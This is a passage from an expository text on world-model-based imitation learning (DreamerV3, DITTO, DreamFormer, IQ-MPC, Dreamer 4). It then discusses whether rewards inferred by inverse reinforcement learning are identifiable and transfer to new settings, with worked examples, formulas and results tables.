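DreamerV3, released in 2023, matched or beat specialized algorithms across eight groups of benchmarks, using the same settings throughout. Its best-known result was in Minecraft, where a player has to gather materials and craft a series of tools before mining a diamond. In each episode, the agent earned 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to the diamond. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, while agents trained with three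 other reinforcement learning algorithms found none.

At the end of training, the agents found diamonds in only 0.4 percent of episodes. They used no human data but did benefit from human knowledge, since the 12 rewarded items mark the steps toward a diamond. The environment also let them craft an item with a single command instead of moving objects around on a screen with a mouse.

An earlier agent, OpenAI's VPT, had reached diamonds by cloning human players and then training with reinforcement learning. That took nine days on 720 graphics processors, while each DreamerV3 agent trained for nine days on just one.

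In this research, "data-efficient" means that an algorithm needs few trial steps, not that it needs few demonstrations. On a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, for example, DreamerV3 scored higher after 100 million steps than earlier agents did after a billion. Larger networks and more training per step further reduced the number of steps needed, so computation can partly replace interaction.

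### Putting demonstrations in the replay buffer

The simplest way to give DreamerV3 demonstrations is to load them into the replay buffer before training starts. They have to include rewards, like the other data in the buffer. The world model can then learn early what success looks like, and some imagined rollouts start from states that an untrained policy would rarely reach.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) used this version of DreamerV3 as a baseline for its own method, Pinductor, in which a language model writes a program that simulates the environment. The tasks were small grid worlds and puzzles in which the agent sees only part of the scene. Both methods received the same ten demonstrations. DreamerV3 then had 1,000 practice episodes, and Pinductor had three.

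The results indicate that seeding can help. In a task where the agent has to open a locked door, seeded DreamerV3 scored higher than Pinductor, which scored higher than DreamerV3 without demonstrations. On most other tasks, seeded DreamerV3 came close to Pinductor or fell behind it, so the ranking there is weaker evidence about the value of the demonstrations. The study did not include a cloned policy. Any benefit probably shrinks as training goes on, because after 1,000 episodes the ten demonstrations make up only about 1 percent of the episodes collected.

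### Rewarding closeness to the expert

DeMoss, Duckworth and colleagues (2023), in *DITTO*, replaced the environment's reward with one computed from demonstrations. They used a world model like that of DreamerV2, the previous version, but without a reward predictor. After training it on recorded play, they ran the expert's recordings through the encoder, which turned each one into a sequence of model states $z_t^E$. The learner starts from one of these states and acts in imagination for 15 steps. At each step it receives the reward

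$$r_t = \frac{z_t^E \cdot z_t^{\pi}}{\max\left(\|z_t^E\|, \|z_t^{\pi}\|\right)^2},$$

where $z_t^{\pi}$ is the learner's own state at that moment. The reward is 1 if the two states are identical. If they point in the same direction but one is twice as long as the other, it is 0.5, and if they are perpendicular, it is 0.

A cloned policy trains only on states the expert visited. DITTO's learner also trains on the states that its own mistakes lead to, and it earns more by getting back to the expert's path than by drifting further away. It can practice these corrections without any new interaction, but it depends on the model being accurate. DeMoss and colleagues cite a bound on how much return the learner can lose in the real environment:

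$$\left| V_r(\pi_E) - V_r(\pi) \right| \le \frac{\alpha R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{TV}}(\rho_E, \rho_{\pi}).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward for a single step, and $D_{\text{TV}}$ measures how far the learner's behavior in the model differs from the expert's real behavior. With DITTO's discount of 0.95, the first fraction equals $400\,\alpha R_{\max}$. A model error of 1 percent thus allows a loss of up to $4R_{\max}$, a fifth of the highest possible return, even if the learner's behavior in the model matches the expert's exactly. This is a worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.

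Tested on five Atari games with between 4 and 1,000 expert episodes, DITTO reached or exceeded the expert's average score in every game. It also did at least as well as three alternatives: ordinary behavioral cloning from the screen, cloning from the world model's states, and a GAIL-style reward inside the world model. In Ms. Pac-Man and Q*bert, most of the methods reached the expert's level with the fewest demonstrations tested, so DITTO had little room to do better.

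The demonstration counts understate how much data DITTO used. Its world models were trained on 1,000 episodes of play by an already skilled agent, even when the learner had only four expert episodes to imitate. This makes the comparison with ordinary cloning uneven, and cloning from the world model's states is the fairer baseline. However, world models trained on a much weaker agent's play worked about as well, because they only had to learn how the game responds. Cloning can't use poor play this way because it would copy the mistakes.

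### DreamFormer: instructions for a robot arm

In *DreamFormer*, Kotb, Weber and colleagues (2026) applied the same reward to a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions. Their data came from about 24 hours of people operating the arm freely, with instructions attached to only about 1 percent of the recordings. The world model again had no reward predictor. It used a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and kept more visual detail than LUMOS, an earlier method of this kind that shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels.

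The CALVIN benchmark gives the arm 1,000 chains of five instructions, and each chain ends at the first failure. The table shows the average number of instructions completed per chain. In the "familiar" column, the arm trained and was tested in the same environment. In the "new" column, it trained in three environments and was tested in a fourth.

| Method | How the policy learns | Familiar | New |
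|---|---|---|---|
| DreamFormer | Matches the expert's states in imagination | 2.52 | 1.30 |
| LUMOS | Matches the expert's states in imagination | 2.34 | Not reported |
| HULC | Cloning | 2.64 | 0.67 |
| HULC, without its gripper-camera controller | Cloning | 2.24 | Not reported |
| RoboFlamingo | Cloning, starting from a pretrained vision-language model | Not reported | 2.48 |
| GR-1 | Cloning, after pretraining on video | Not reported | 3.06 |

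Cloning was slightly better in the familiar environment, and DreamFormer did almost twice as well as HULC in the new one. Kotb and colleagues take this as a sign that learned dynamics carry over to new settings more readily than a cloned policy does. That is hard to accept as a general conclusion, because two other cloned policies in the table, RoboFlamingo and GR-1, did far better than DreamFormer in the new environment while training on only the recordings with instructions. They had the advantage of pretraining on much larger collections of images or video. The new environment also changed the desk's color and the placement of objects but not how objects move, so it tested only whether the learner could cope with a changed appearance.

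Kotb and colleagues also isolated the effect of the reward by keeping the imagined rollouts but training the policy to reproduce the expert's actions. The score fell from 2.44 to 1.70, a larger drop than from any change to the world model's architecture. This supports the matching reward, although the replacement was a weak form of cloning. It trained the policy to reproduce the expert's action at a given moment even if the learner's rollout had drifted to a different state, where that action may have been wrong. It also scored far below HULC, so better cloning is possible on this benchmark.

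### Decoding a reward from learned values

Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning*, infer a reward without training a network to predict it. Their method, IQ-MPC, is based on TD-MPC2, a world-model algorithm that, unlike Dreamer, does not reconstruct images. It collects trial steps in the environment and uses them, together with the demonstrations, to learn the dynamics and a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action. By definition, $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so subtracting the second part leaves the reward:

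$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

If braking has a value of 5, the next state has a value of 4 and the discount is 0.9, the decoded reward is $5 - 0.9 \times 4 = 1.4$. Training adjusts the values to give the expert's behavior a higher decoded return than the learner's, and adjusts the policy to close that gap. This is the same adversarial setup as in MaxEnt IRL and GAIL, but with $Q$ in place of a separate reward or classifier.

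However, the demonstrations do not fully determine $Q$. Adding the same number to the value of every action in a state leaves a soft-optimal policy unchanged but adds potential-based shaping to the decoded reward. AIRL has a second function to absorb this shaping. IQ-MPC instead penalizes large rewards, which favors a small reward among the many that fit the demonstrations but does not guarantee that it is the true one.

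To choose an action, IQ-MPC plans three steps ahead. It simulates 512 action sequences in its model, scores them by their decoded rewards and the value of the final state, and improves the best ones over six rounds. Then it takes the first action and plans again.

Li and colleagues tested it on a simulated hand with 100 demonstrations per task. It turned a key in 87 percent of attempts, held an object in 96 percent and twirled a pen in 73 percent. The best results from three earlier methods on these tasks were 72, 13 and 0 percent. With slower training, it could also reach the expert's level at holding the object from five demonstrations. All these methods interact with the environment. Li and colleagues did not compare them with a cloned policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the interaction was worthwhile.

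They also checked the decoded rewards against the true ones. On four simulated robots, the correlations were between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.49 to 0.88 for an earlier method that decodes rewards from $Q$ without a world model. These correlations are high for a learner trained without the true reward, but they were measured in the environments where IQ-MPC trained. Li and colleagues did not test whether a decoded reward could train a new policy under different dynamics, a test that AIRL's action-dependent reward failed.

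### Cloning first, then practicing

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, combined behavioral cloning with imagined practice. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play by paid contractors and did not interact with the game at all during training. It learned in three phases:

1. **World model.** A transformer with two billion parameters learned to predict the video of the game from the players' mouse and keyboard actions.
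2. **Cloning and rewards.** The researchers divided the route to a diamond into 20 kinds of task, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe. The dataset already recorded when players achieved these things. The network learned to predict the players' actions for each task and, separately, the moments of success.
3. **Practice.** The cloned policy then played inside the world model and improved through reinforcement learning on the predicted successes.

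In the third phase, Dreamer 4 sorts imagined steps into those that turned out better than the critic's estimate, $D^+$, and those that turned out worse, $D^-$. The policy minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{0.5}{|D^+|} \sum_{D^+} \ln \pi(a \mid s) + \frac{0.5}{|D^-|} \sum_{D^-} \ln \pi(a \mid s) + \frac{0.3}{N} \sum \text{KL}\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{cloned}}\right],$$

where $N$ is the total number of steps. Only the direction of the surprise counts and not its size, so the method doesn't need DreamerV3's return normalization. The last term keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the cloned one. Without such a limit, practice in a learned simulator can discover tricks that work only because the simulator is wrong.

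Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone. The table gives success rates over 1,000 hour-long games. All but the first two agents in the table followed a fixed list of 25 subtasks that the researchers wrote, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT's cloned policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
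| Cloning from scratch, without subtasks | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cloning from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Cloning, starting from the vision-language model Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Cloning, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Dreamer 4 (the previous agent plus practice) | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

The last two rows show what imagined practice adds to a cloned policy. Practice barely changed the success rate for the stone pickaxe, which the clone could already craft, but raised the rate for the iron pickaxe by more than two thirds. It also cut the average time to craft an iron pickaxe from 17 minutes to 13. Only the agent that practiced obtained diamonds, in about seven games. If practice made no difference, the chance of all seven successes going to that agent would be less than 1 percent, so the effect is probably real, though small.

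A world model can also improve a cloned policy that never practices inside it. In the table, most of the progress on the iron pickaxe, from 0.6 to 16.9 percent, came from cloning with a network that had first learned to predict video, before any reinforcement learning. GR-1's strong results on CALVIN followed the same kind of pretraining.

Dreamer 4 used about 100 times less data than VPT's cloned policy, which trained on 270,000 hours of web video. The world model explains only part of this difference, because the contractors' recordings that Dreamer 4 used were also better labeled and more relevant. VPT's web videos had no record of the players' actions, so another network had to infer them. Even a policy simply cloned from the contractors' recordings, without a world model or subtasks, crafted stone pickaxes, which VPT's cloned policy never did.

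The world model needed few action labels. When Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but included the players' actions for only 100 hours, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as accurately as it did with all the labels. If this holds for robots, a world model could learn much of the dynamics from ordinary video, and only a small share of the data would have to come from someone operating the robot. But the cloning phase still needs recorded actions.

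DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds from 1,400 hours of interaction and no demonstrations, while Dreamer 4 learned to do so from 2,541 hours of demonstrations and no interaction. Their success rates, 0.4 and 0.7 percent respectively, are not directly comparable because Dreamer 4 had longer games but also had to craft items with a mouse, as human players do.

### Which of these methods infer a reward?

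All of these methods give the learner a reward to optimize, but only IQ-MPC infers it from the expert's behavior.

| Method | Source of the reward | Infers the expert's reward? | Interaction during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 with demonstrations in its buffer | The environment | No | Yes |
| DITTO and DreamFormer | A fixed formula for closeness to a recording | No | None |
| IQ-MPC | Values learned from demonstrations and trial steps | Yes | Yes |
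| Dreamer 4 | Labels on events in the recordings | No | None |

DITTO and DreamFormer infer a policy, even though they use reinforcement learning, because their reward measures similarity to the expert rather than explaining the expert's choices. Dreamer 4 first infers a policy, then optimizes goals its developers chose. Seeded DreamerV3 is ordinary reinforcement learning sped up by demonstrations, and it could learn the task without them. IQ-MPC is a form of IRL. So is part of SAILOR, which uses a Dreamer world model and an inferred reward to correct a cloned policy.

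The source of the reward matters most when conditions change. Suppose a car learns from recordings of driving on dry roads, and its world model is then updated with how the car behaves on ice. DITTO's reward would still lead the car to reproduce the dry-road drives, including speeds that are now dangerous. Labels such as "arrived" and "collided" would keep their meaning, so a method like Dreamer 4 could practice toward the right goals in the updated model, provided that staying close to the old cloned policy did not prevent it from adapting. But someone has to supply those labels. Minecraft records when a player mines a diamond, but a video of someone folding a shirt has no label marking when the shirt is folded well enough. IQ-MPC needs no labels, and its decoded reward might work on ice, but only if shaping has not mixed the values it learned on dry roads into that reward.

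## Does an inferred reward capture what the demonstrator wanted?

An inferred reward can fit every demonstration and still be wrong about what the demonstrator wanted. The muddy field needs only one more detail to show this. In the original example, mud turned out to cost 2.485 points. Suppose the muddy path is also the only shaded one, and that on a cold day some walkers prefer to stay in the sun. Everyone who takes the short route now gets both the mud and the shade, so the recorded walks determine only the total of the two costs:

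$$c_{\text{mud}} + c_{\text{shade}} = 2.485.$$

Once the mud dries, only the cost of shade remains, and the predicted share of walkers on the short route is

$$P(\text{short}) = \frac{36\,e^{-c_{\text{shade}}}}{36\,e^{-c_{\text{shade}}} + 7}.$$

If the walkers disliked only the mud, the share rises to 84 percent. If they disliked only the shade, it stays at 30 percent. Any figure in between fits the data equally well, and if they liked shade, the share rises above 84 percent. Recording a million more walks would not narrow the range, because every walk through the mud also goes through the shade.

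The MaxEnt algorithm still returns a single answer. It starts with both weights at zero, and since the two features have the same value on every route, each update changes both weights equally. It ends with a penalty of 1.24 points for each and predicts a share of 60 percent. The even split comes from the starting weights, not from the walkers' choices. A cloned policy predicts 30 percent, which is no better supported.

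### What one environment can determine

The muddy field at least had a short list of features. Without one, the ambiguity is much larger, and it has an exact form. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a theorem that other researchers had proved a year earlier. Take the policy $\pi$ of a soft-optimal expert and choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. Exactly one reward then makes $\pi$ soft-optimal with $v(s)$ as the values of the states:

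$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Even if the learner knows the expert's policy perfectly, a model with 10,000 states leaves 10,000 numbers in the reward undetermined. The rewards that fit the policy differ only by potential-based shaping, so they all lead to the same behavior in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

Setting every $v(s)$ to zero gives the reward $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which AIRL learns when its reward function is unrestricted. This reward fits the demonstrations exactly as well as the true reward does. So, apart from knowledge of the dynamics, a reward learner gets no information from one environment that a cloned policy doesn't also contain. Anything else it infers about the expert's aims comes from its assumptions, such as a list of features or AIRL's rule that the reward depends only on the state.

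### Adding a second environment

The ambiguity shrinks if the learner also watches an expert who has the same reward but faces different dynamics. The formula above must give the same reward for both experts, so for every state and action

$$\log \pi_1 + v_1 - \gamma_1 T_1 v_1 = \log \pi_2 + v_2 - \gamma_2 T_2 v_2,$$

where $T_i v_i$ is the average value of the next state in environment $i$. With 100 states and 4 actions, this makes 400 equations for 200 unknown values. Rolland and colleagues proved that the equations determine the reward, up to a constant added everywhere, exactly when

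$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|\mathcal{A}|}} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|\mathcal{A}|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1,$$

where $T^i_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$. The condition held in all 100 of their trials with randomly generated dynamics. It also held on a grid of 100 cells where one expert's moves went in a random direction 20 percent of the time and the other's 40 percent. Two experts with different discount factors can sometimes be enough even if they share the same dynamics.

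But a second environment doesn't always determine the reward. In the three-state example from the discussion of AIRL, the agent moves from $S$ to either $A$ or $B$ and then returns. Watching a second expert after the two actions' destinations are swapped shows whether the expert wants to be at $A$ or just likes action $a$. It doesn't show how much the expert values being at $S$, because the agent is there every other step in both environments. A learner could add 5 to the reward at $S$ and subtract 5 at both $A$ and $B$, and the result would still fit both experts' behavior.

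Rolland and colleagues proved that when an environment contains a variable that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather, some parts of the reward stay hidden however many experts the learner watches. If an expert enjoys sunshine, their choices won't reveal it, because no action makes the sun come out. For the same reason, the gap is often harmless. If watching an expert in a new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward, then any reward that fits the experts already observed leads to the right behavior there. In a windy grid world, four experts who faced different winds were enough to predict behavior in any other wind, although the reward remained undetermined.

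Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features can remove the remaining ambiguity. In a standard economic model of a firm's investment decisions, which includes random shocks to productivity, the behavior of two experts was not enough to identify an unrestricted reward. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the same behavior determined the weights exactly. This works because those three quantities, unlike mud and shade, vary separately.

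### Nearly identical environments

These results assume that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how much can go wrong when the learner has only recordings of the experts' behavior. Their example is in effect an agent that prefers a lit room to a dark one but has almost no control over where it goes. In the first environment, it ends up in the dark room 75 percent of the time, whatever it does. In the second, it ends up there 25 percent of the time, except that one action, taken in the dark room, makes staying there slightly more likely.

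The rank condition holds no matter how slight that influence is. But a reward with the opposite sign, which prefers the dark, explains the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. With few recordings, a learner could easily infer this reward instead. If the agent then moves to an environment where it can choose to stay in the lit room, the inferred reward makes it leave.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. Each environment has a set of reward changes that don't affect behavior there, and this set forms a flat subspace, like a line or a plane. Let $\theta$ be the smallest angle between the two subspaces, leaving out the constant shift that they always share. If both experts are within $\hat{\varepsilon}$ of optimal under the inferred reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

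$$\varepsilon = \frac{C\,\hat{\varepsilon}}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}.$$

Halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. The constant $C$ can also be enormous. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one of its factors is $4^{12}$, or about 17 million. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so typical losses may be far smaller. In a simulated grid, rewards were inferred from two experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. These rewards transferred better as the winds grew stronger, as the theory predicts.

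A more modest result applies to a single expert. A reward inferred in one environment is approximately right in environments with similar enough dynamics. For example, a reward learned on dry roads might be adequate on damp ones, even if it fails on ice.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

If some environments reveal more than others, a learner should ask for demonstrations in the most informative ones. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner first watches the expert in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the one where the expert's behavior depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After the initial phase, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. In other environments, some error may remain no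 matter how many demonstrations the learner sees.

The researchers directly tested whether a reward transfers better than a policy. They gave the learners 100 demonstrations in small, randomly generated environments, then measured the worst loss across 1,000 new ones. Lower numbers in the table are better. The environments in the "evenly different" column all differed from one another by about the same amount, while the "mixed" column included both similar and very different environments.

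| Method | Evenly different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, choosing the most informative environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, taking the environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloned policy, from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Single robust policy, from several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, the inferred reward transferred worse than the cloned policy, even though the reward learner could optimize a new policy for each test environment while the cloned policy stayed the same. The inferred reward was ambiguous, and optimizing it was evidently worse than not adapting. With demonstrations from several well-chosen environments, reward inference did best in both columns. The environments were random tables of transitions, which have little of the structure of streets or robots,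 so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to practical problems.

In a second experiment, the learner could choose which of 100 small mazes the expert would demonstrate. When it chose from the start, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal expert that cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that it values all the other cells equally. A person in the same maze might search for a way out or give up, and the learner would then infer the wrong reward.

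### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

IRL always relies on a *behavioral model*, an assumption about how the demonstrator's choices follow from the reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors the standard models are robust to. They studied the always-optimal expert, the soft-optimal expert, and the *Boltzmann-rational* expert, who also favors better actions but judges each one as if all later choices will be perfect. In the soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models, a *temperature* sets how random the choices are.

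| Assumed expert | Errors that still leave the best policy correct | Errors that still leave the ranking of all policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the real expert takes the best actions most often | Wrong temperature only |
| Soft-optimal | Some, but with no simple description | Wrong temperature only |

The Boltzmann-rational model is fairly robust to wrong assumptions if the machine only has to find the best policy for the same environment. But none of the models is reliably robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics.

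The stream example shows how a mistake about the dynamics can distort the inferred reward. Using the bridge loses 3 points, and crossing the ice loses 1 if it holds and 9 if it breaks. Suppose the walkers know that the ice holds 90 percent of the time. Crossing it then loses 1.8 points on average, and 77 percent of them do so. Now suppose a learner knows the losses for the bridge and for ice that holds, but believes the ice holds only half the time. To explain the same choices, it infers that falling through loses only 2.6 points, which would mean that the walkers prefer falling into the stream to using the bridge.

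*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that nearly correct assumptions don't guarantee nearly correct rewards. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that they would. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If the assumed discount factor or dynamics are even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can reach 0.5. Arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy can make the distance even larger, as in the earlier example of the agent with almost no control over the light.

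Suppose someone can accept a loss of 895 points now for a gain of 1,000 points next year. With a discount factor of 0.90, the offer is worth $900 - 895 = 5$ points, and a soft-optimal person accepts it 99 percent of the time. A learner that knows the gain but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 infers a loss of 905 points. Correcting the discount factor but keeping the inferred loss makes the offer appear to be worth -5 points, so a machine would almost always decline it.

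The reversal depends on a large loss and a large gain that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out some rewards in advance could avoid some of these problems, as long as the true reward is not ruled out too. Their theorems therefore show that mild errors can be disastrous, but not how often this happens. Still, researchers' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so errors much larger than 0.01 are likely in practice.

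### Can behavior separate goals from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that a learner cannot infer both the reward and the behavioral model from demonstrations without further assumptions. Suppose walkers choose trajectories with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta R(\tau))$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly they favor higher returns. Then $\beta = 1$ with return $R$ and $\beta = -1$ with return $-R$ give the same probabilities for the walks. The walkers might dislike mud and choose sensibly, or love mud and consistently choose badly. They might also want nothing in particular and follow a fixed habit.

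Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because reversing two signs adds almost no complexity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result as a set of impossibility theorems for learners that infer the reward and the behavioral model together from a single data source and favor explanations that are simple overall. Their own results, which tolerate a wrong temperature, don't contradict this because they assume that the temperature is positive.

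That assumption seems safe for people avoiding mud, but less safe for a smoker who buys cigarettes every day and says each time that this pack will be the last. The purchases could reflect a preference for smoking or a failure to act on a preference for quitting. What the smoker says is useful evidence, but the learner needs another assumption from outside the recorded behavior to decide how far to trust it.

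Chan and colleagues argued in 2021 that a demonstrator's irrationality can help the learner if its form is known. In the muddy field example, if all the walkers had the same preferences and never erred, they would all take the middle route, and the learner could infer only that this route was best. Because they sometimes take the others, the learner can use the frequencies to estimate how much worse those routes are. The same could be true of systematic biases, such as impatience or risk aversion, if the learner models them correctly.

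According to Skalse and Abate, experiments by Chan and colleagues confirmed that a wrong behavioral model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but also showed that a more accurate model reduces them. The second finding is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems, and it gives researchers a reason to improve their models of people even though none will be perfect. It does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because researchers still have to learn how people err from something other than the demonstrations.

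### Testing a reward by starting again

An inferred reward often looks good because the policy trained alongside it behaves well. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* why this is weak evidence. Suppose a user prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, but the inferred reward ranks $A$ above $C$ and $C$ above $B$. A policy that maximizes this reward will correctly choose $A$ when it can, but if $A$ is blocked, it will choose $C$, the user's least favorite outcome.

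Gleave and colleagues therefore compared learned rewards with the true one directly. Their measure first removes any potential-based shaping and then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}},$$

so 0 means perfect agreement, 0.71 means no correlation and 1 means exact opposition. They applied it to the walled maze from the original AIRL study and also used each reward to train new policies from scratch. Returns closer to zero are better.

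| Source of the reward | Distance from the true reward | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, same maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | Not applicable | -5.19 | -6.59 |
| Examples labeled with the true reward | 0.04 | Not applicable | -5.47 | -6.30 |
| Comparisons between trajectories | 0.07 | Not applicable | -5.57 | -5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 0.57 | -5.43 | -27.3 | -22.7 |
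| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | 0.78 | -5.05 | -30.7 | -29.0 |

The policies that trained alongside the AIRL rewards were excellent, but new policies trained on those rewards did badly even when the wall had not moved. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable in the situations that the original policy visited but poor in others, which a new policy visits early in training. Several other studies found that state-only AIRL rewards worked well after the wall moved. Since the task was the same, the difference probably comes from implementation details, so using AIRL does not guarantee a transferable reward. The labeled examples and comparisons produced far better rewards, but they also gave the learner information about poor behavior, which expert demonstrations usually lack.

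McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the same kind of failure in more detail. They learned rewards from simulated preferences between pairs of short trajectories, not from demonstrations, so the findings bear on IRL only indirectly. On the half-cheetah, training the original policy for longer between rounds of comparisons improved that policy but made the final reward worse at training new ones. They suspect that the comparisons came to include mostly good behavior, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements of an untrained policy. If so, IRL could be at greater risk, because its demonstrations may contain only good behavior.

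In a small grid world, McKinney and colleagues found that a single reward network sometimes gave very high rewards to places the data didn't cover, and new policies trained on it went there. Averaging five networks lowered these false peaks, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. They argue that a method whose reward can't train a new policy is at most a form of policy learning. By that standard, some successful uses of AIRL would count as policy learning.

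### Rewards that follow the demonstrations too closely

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the maximum entropy objective itself can keep an inferred reward from capturing the task. The objective raises the reward of states the expert visited and lowers the reward of states only the learner visited. With a flexible neural network and no carefully chosen features, the reward can end up high along the expert's paths and low everywhere else. In the paper's simplest test, a point had to reach the center of a square, and four demonstrations approached it from different corners. AIRL learned a reward shaped like an X. A reward that captured the task would be highest at the center and decrease with distance in every direction, so that an agent starting anywhere could tell which way to go.

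Their alternative adjusts the reward according to what it teaches. A policy with parameters $\theta$ takes a reinforcement learning step of size $\alpha$ on the current reward $r_\psi$, and the algorithm then checks whether the updated policy acts more like the expert:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta; r_\psi), \qquad \min_\psi \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \left\| \pi_{\theta'}(s) - a \right\|^2,$$

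where $J$ is the expected return. The loss is the same as in behavioral cloning, but its gradient passes through the policy update and changes the reward. Because the policy explores while it learns, the reward has to give useful guidance in states the expert never visited.

When the point started in new positions, policies trained on the BC-IRL reward finished 0.04 from the center on average, compared with 0.53 for AIRL and 0.36 for exact MaxEnt IRL. With only three training runs per method, the standard errors for AIRL and MaxEnt were larger than the averages. When the new policy trained on AIRL's reward for three times as long, its distance fell to 0.08. The AIRL reward therefore roughly captured where the expert wanted to go, but it was hard to learn from.

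A stronger test used a simulated robot arm. The learners received 100 demonstrations of reaching for targets in a small region, and the researchers then enlarged the region in three stages. The table shows success rates.

| Method | Slightly larger | Larger | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL reward, new policy | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL reward, new policy | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| Cloned policy, no retraining | 86% | 56% | 35% |
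| GAIL policy, no retraining | 88% | 58% | 37% |

In the two smaller regions, both rewards did better than the cloned policy, and in the middle one the difference was large. In the largest region, the AIRL reward lost its entire advantage. As in other such comparisons, the rewards had the benefit of being used for new training in the test setting. The targets changed but the dynamics did not, so the experiment shows that a reward can extend to new goals, but doesn't test whether it can extend to changed dynamics, such as a robot with a damaged joint. Within those limits, it is good evidence that the method of inferring a reward matters as much as the decision to infer one.

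### What "capturing intent" can mean

People who say that a reward captures intent may be making any of several claims, and some require much more than others.

| Claim about the reward | What it requires | In the muddy field |
|---|---|---|
| It reproduces the demonstrated behavior | Enough demonstrations and a good optimizer | Any division of the 2.485 points will do |
| It leads to the right behavior in a particular new environment | Demonstrations that separate whatever the new environment separates, and a good enough behavioral model | Some walks with mud but no shade, or shade but no mud |
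| It leads to the right behavior in any environment | Demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics, or a correct restriction on the reward | Separate variation in everything walkers care about, including hills |
| It gives the demonstrator's actual reasons | All of this, plus a correct account of the demonstrator's beliefs, patience and mistakes | Knowledge of whether the walkers saw the mud before they chose |

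Most engineers only need the behavior to be right in a few new environments, which doesn't require fully identifying the reward. Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish using IRL to imitate someone, where the inferred preferences need not be the real ones, from using it to learn what a person wants, where they must be. The Google Maps reward shows how much these two uses can differ. If someone corrected the map but kept the large bonus for the mislabeled road in Nottingham, the app would start sending people out of their way to drive on it.

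## How many demonstrations and how much interaction each route needs

Reward inference can sometimes work with fewer demonstrations than cloning because it can use planning or practice, while cloning relies entirely on its demonstrations. Someone who only wants to imitate an expert might therefore still choose to infer a reward. Advocates of both methods call them data-efficient, but they often count different things. Demonstrations require an expert's time, and interaction requires time in a simulator or on a robot, which can break something while it learns. Methods also differ in how much computation they need.

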